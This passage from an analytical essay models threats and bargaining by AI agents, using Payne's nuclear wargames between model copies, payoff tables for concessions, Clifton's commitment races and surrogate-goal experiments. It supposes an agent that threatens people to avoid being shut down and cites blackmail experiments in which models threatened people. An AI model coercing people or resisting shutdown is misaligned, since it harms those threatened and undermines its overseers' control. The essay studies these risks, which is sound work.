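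This looks like the harder line that human governments take, even though the models had no angry voters to answer to. But Payne doesn't establish how often opponents would have de-escalated without a nuclear move. The models were also playing superpower leaders with a great deal at stake, and they may have learned from human writing how such leaders are supposed to behave. The two rivals threatened each other, so the games don't test whether a model would concede to protect someone outside the conflict.

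Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it, which would mean that AI agents able to make believable threats are more dangerous to each other. The evidence is one game per model, played against a copy of itself, and these games give the conclusion little support. Two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4, but two copies of Gemini, which did not, reached it on turn 1.

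### One concession and many attackers

The first worked example valued the concession at 100 and the loss from encouraging others at 20. That loss would be 20 if, for example, two other groups each became 10 percentage points more likely to extract a concession worth 100.

Far more AI agents than human groups might learn from a single success, especially if the agents were copies of one model or used the same records. With twenty agents instead of two, the government's loss from encouraging others rises to 200. The table shows how much harm the attacker would then have to threaten to make the government concede.

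| | Cost of encouraging others: 20 | Cost of encouraging others: 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the harm continues after a concession | 240 | 600 |
| All the harm stops | 120 | 300 |

Full assurance halves the harm an attacker needs, from 240 for a half-trusted human group to 120. But if twenty other agents are watching, even an attacker with full assurance needs 300. The two effects cancel out at fourteen agents, where the attacker needs 240.

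These numbers are based on the assumption that every agent sees the concession and could make a similar demand. A secret concession might not encourage any other agents. If the other agents were copies of the attacker, a verifiable promise might also bind all of them, which would make conceding less harmful again. News of a refusal could spread as quickly as news of a concession, so a single public refusal by a government might deter many attackers at once.

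### Attackers with nothing to gain from a refusal

Many armed groups benefit from attacks that win no concession, because the attacks bring recruits, money or status. An AI agent may need none of these. Clifton's simple threat game shows why that matters:

| | Attacker | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target gives in | +5 | −5 |
| Threat, target refuses and attacker carries it out | −2 | −10 |

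If p is the probability that the target gives in, making the threat pays when

5p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed 2/7, or about 29 percent. Reliable refusal therefore deters an agent that wants only the concession, though not, as in the earlier hostage example, a group that values publicity enough.

An agent that wants to keep running is harder to deter. Suppose its operators will shut it down unless the target gives in, and it values a shutdown at −3. Doing nothing then leaves it with −3 and a failed threat with −5, while a successful threat still leaves it with +5. Making the threat pays when

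5p − 5(1 − p) > −3

which means that p has to exceed only 20 percent. This agent would still do nothing if it were certain of a refusal, but the target has to refuse more reliably to deter it. The blackmail experiments suggest that this possibility deserves attention, although the models in them threatened the people who could grant the demand. A human operator who wants publicity would also bring back the motive that the agent itself lacks.

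### When both sides can bind themselves

Even when carrying out a one-off threat would leave the attacker worse off, the threat becomes credible if the attacker can remove its own option to back down. The target can also commit itself to never conceding. Clifton calls the result a commitment race, since each side wants to commit first.

This resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Clifton's version, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. When both choose at random as the theory predicts, each drives straight on 10 percent of the time and they crash 1 percent of the time. Over 100 independent encounters, the chance of at least one crash is about 63 percent, and AI agents could bargain far more often than governments and armed groups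 do. If the threat is against bystanders, a crash also harms them, and the payoffs don't include that harm.

Greater transparency could make dangerous commitments less likely or more likely. Clifton notes that a rival under close watch has more trouble preparing such a commitment in secret, but that it also has less reason to make one if nobody can see it.

Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, which are meant to make a failed bargain less harmful. The target gives its AI representative an extra goal that the target doesn't really care about, such as preventing an attacker from burning the attacker's own money. If the representative reacts to a threat to burn $100 exactly as it would to a threat to spend $100 on hurting the target, the attacker can threaten to burn the money instead. The attacker keeps its chance of a concession, and if the representative refuses, carrying out the threat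 harms only the attacker.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving language models a surrogate goal. Describing the goal in the instructions worked much less well than training the models further on examples. A three-step procedure did about as well as the training and had the fewest side effects. The model first checks whether the threat is against the surrogate goal, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally answers the rewritten version without seeing the original.

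In principle, the same idea could protect bystanders if attackers threatened to burn money instead of harming people. But the attacker has to believe that the target minds both equally. A company's AI representative might be able to prove this about itself, while an elected government could hardly convince anyone that it minded losing money as much as the deaths of its citizens.
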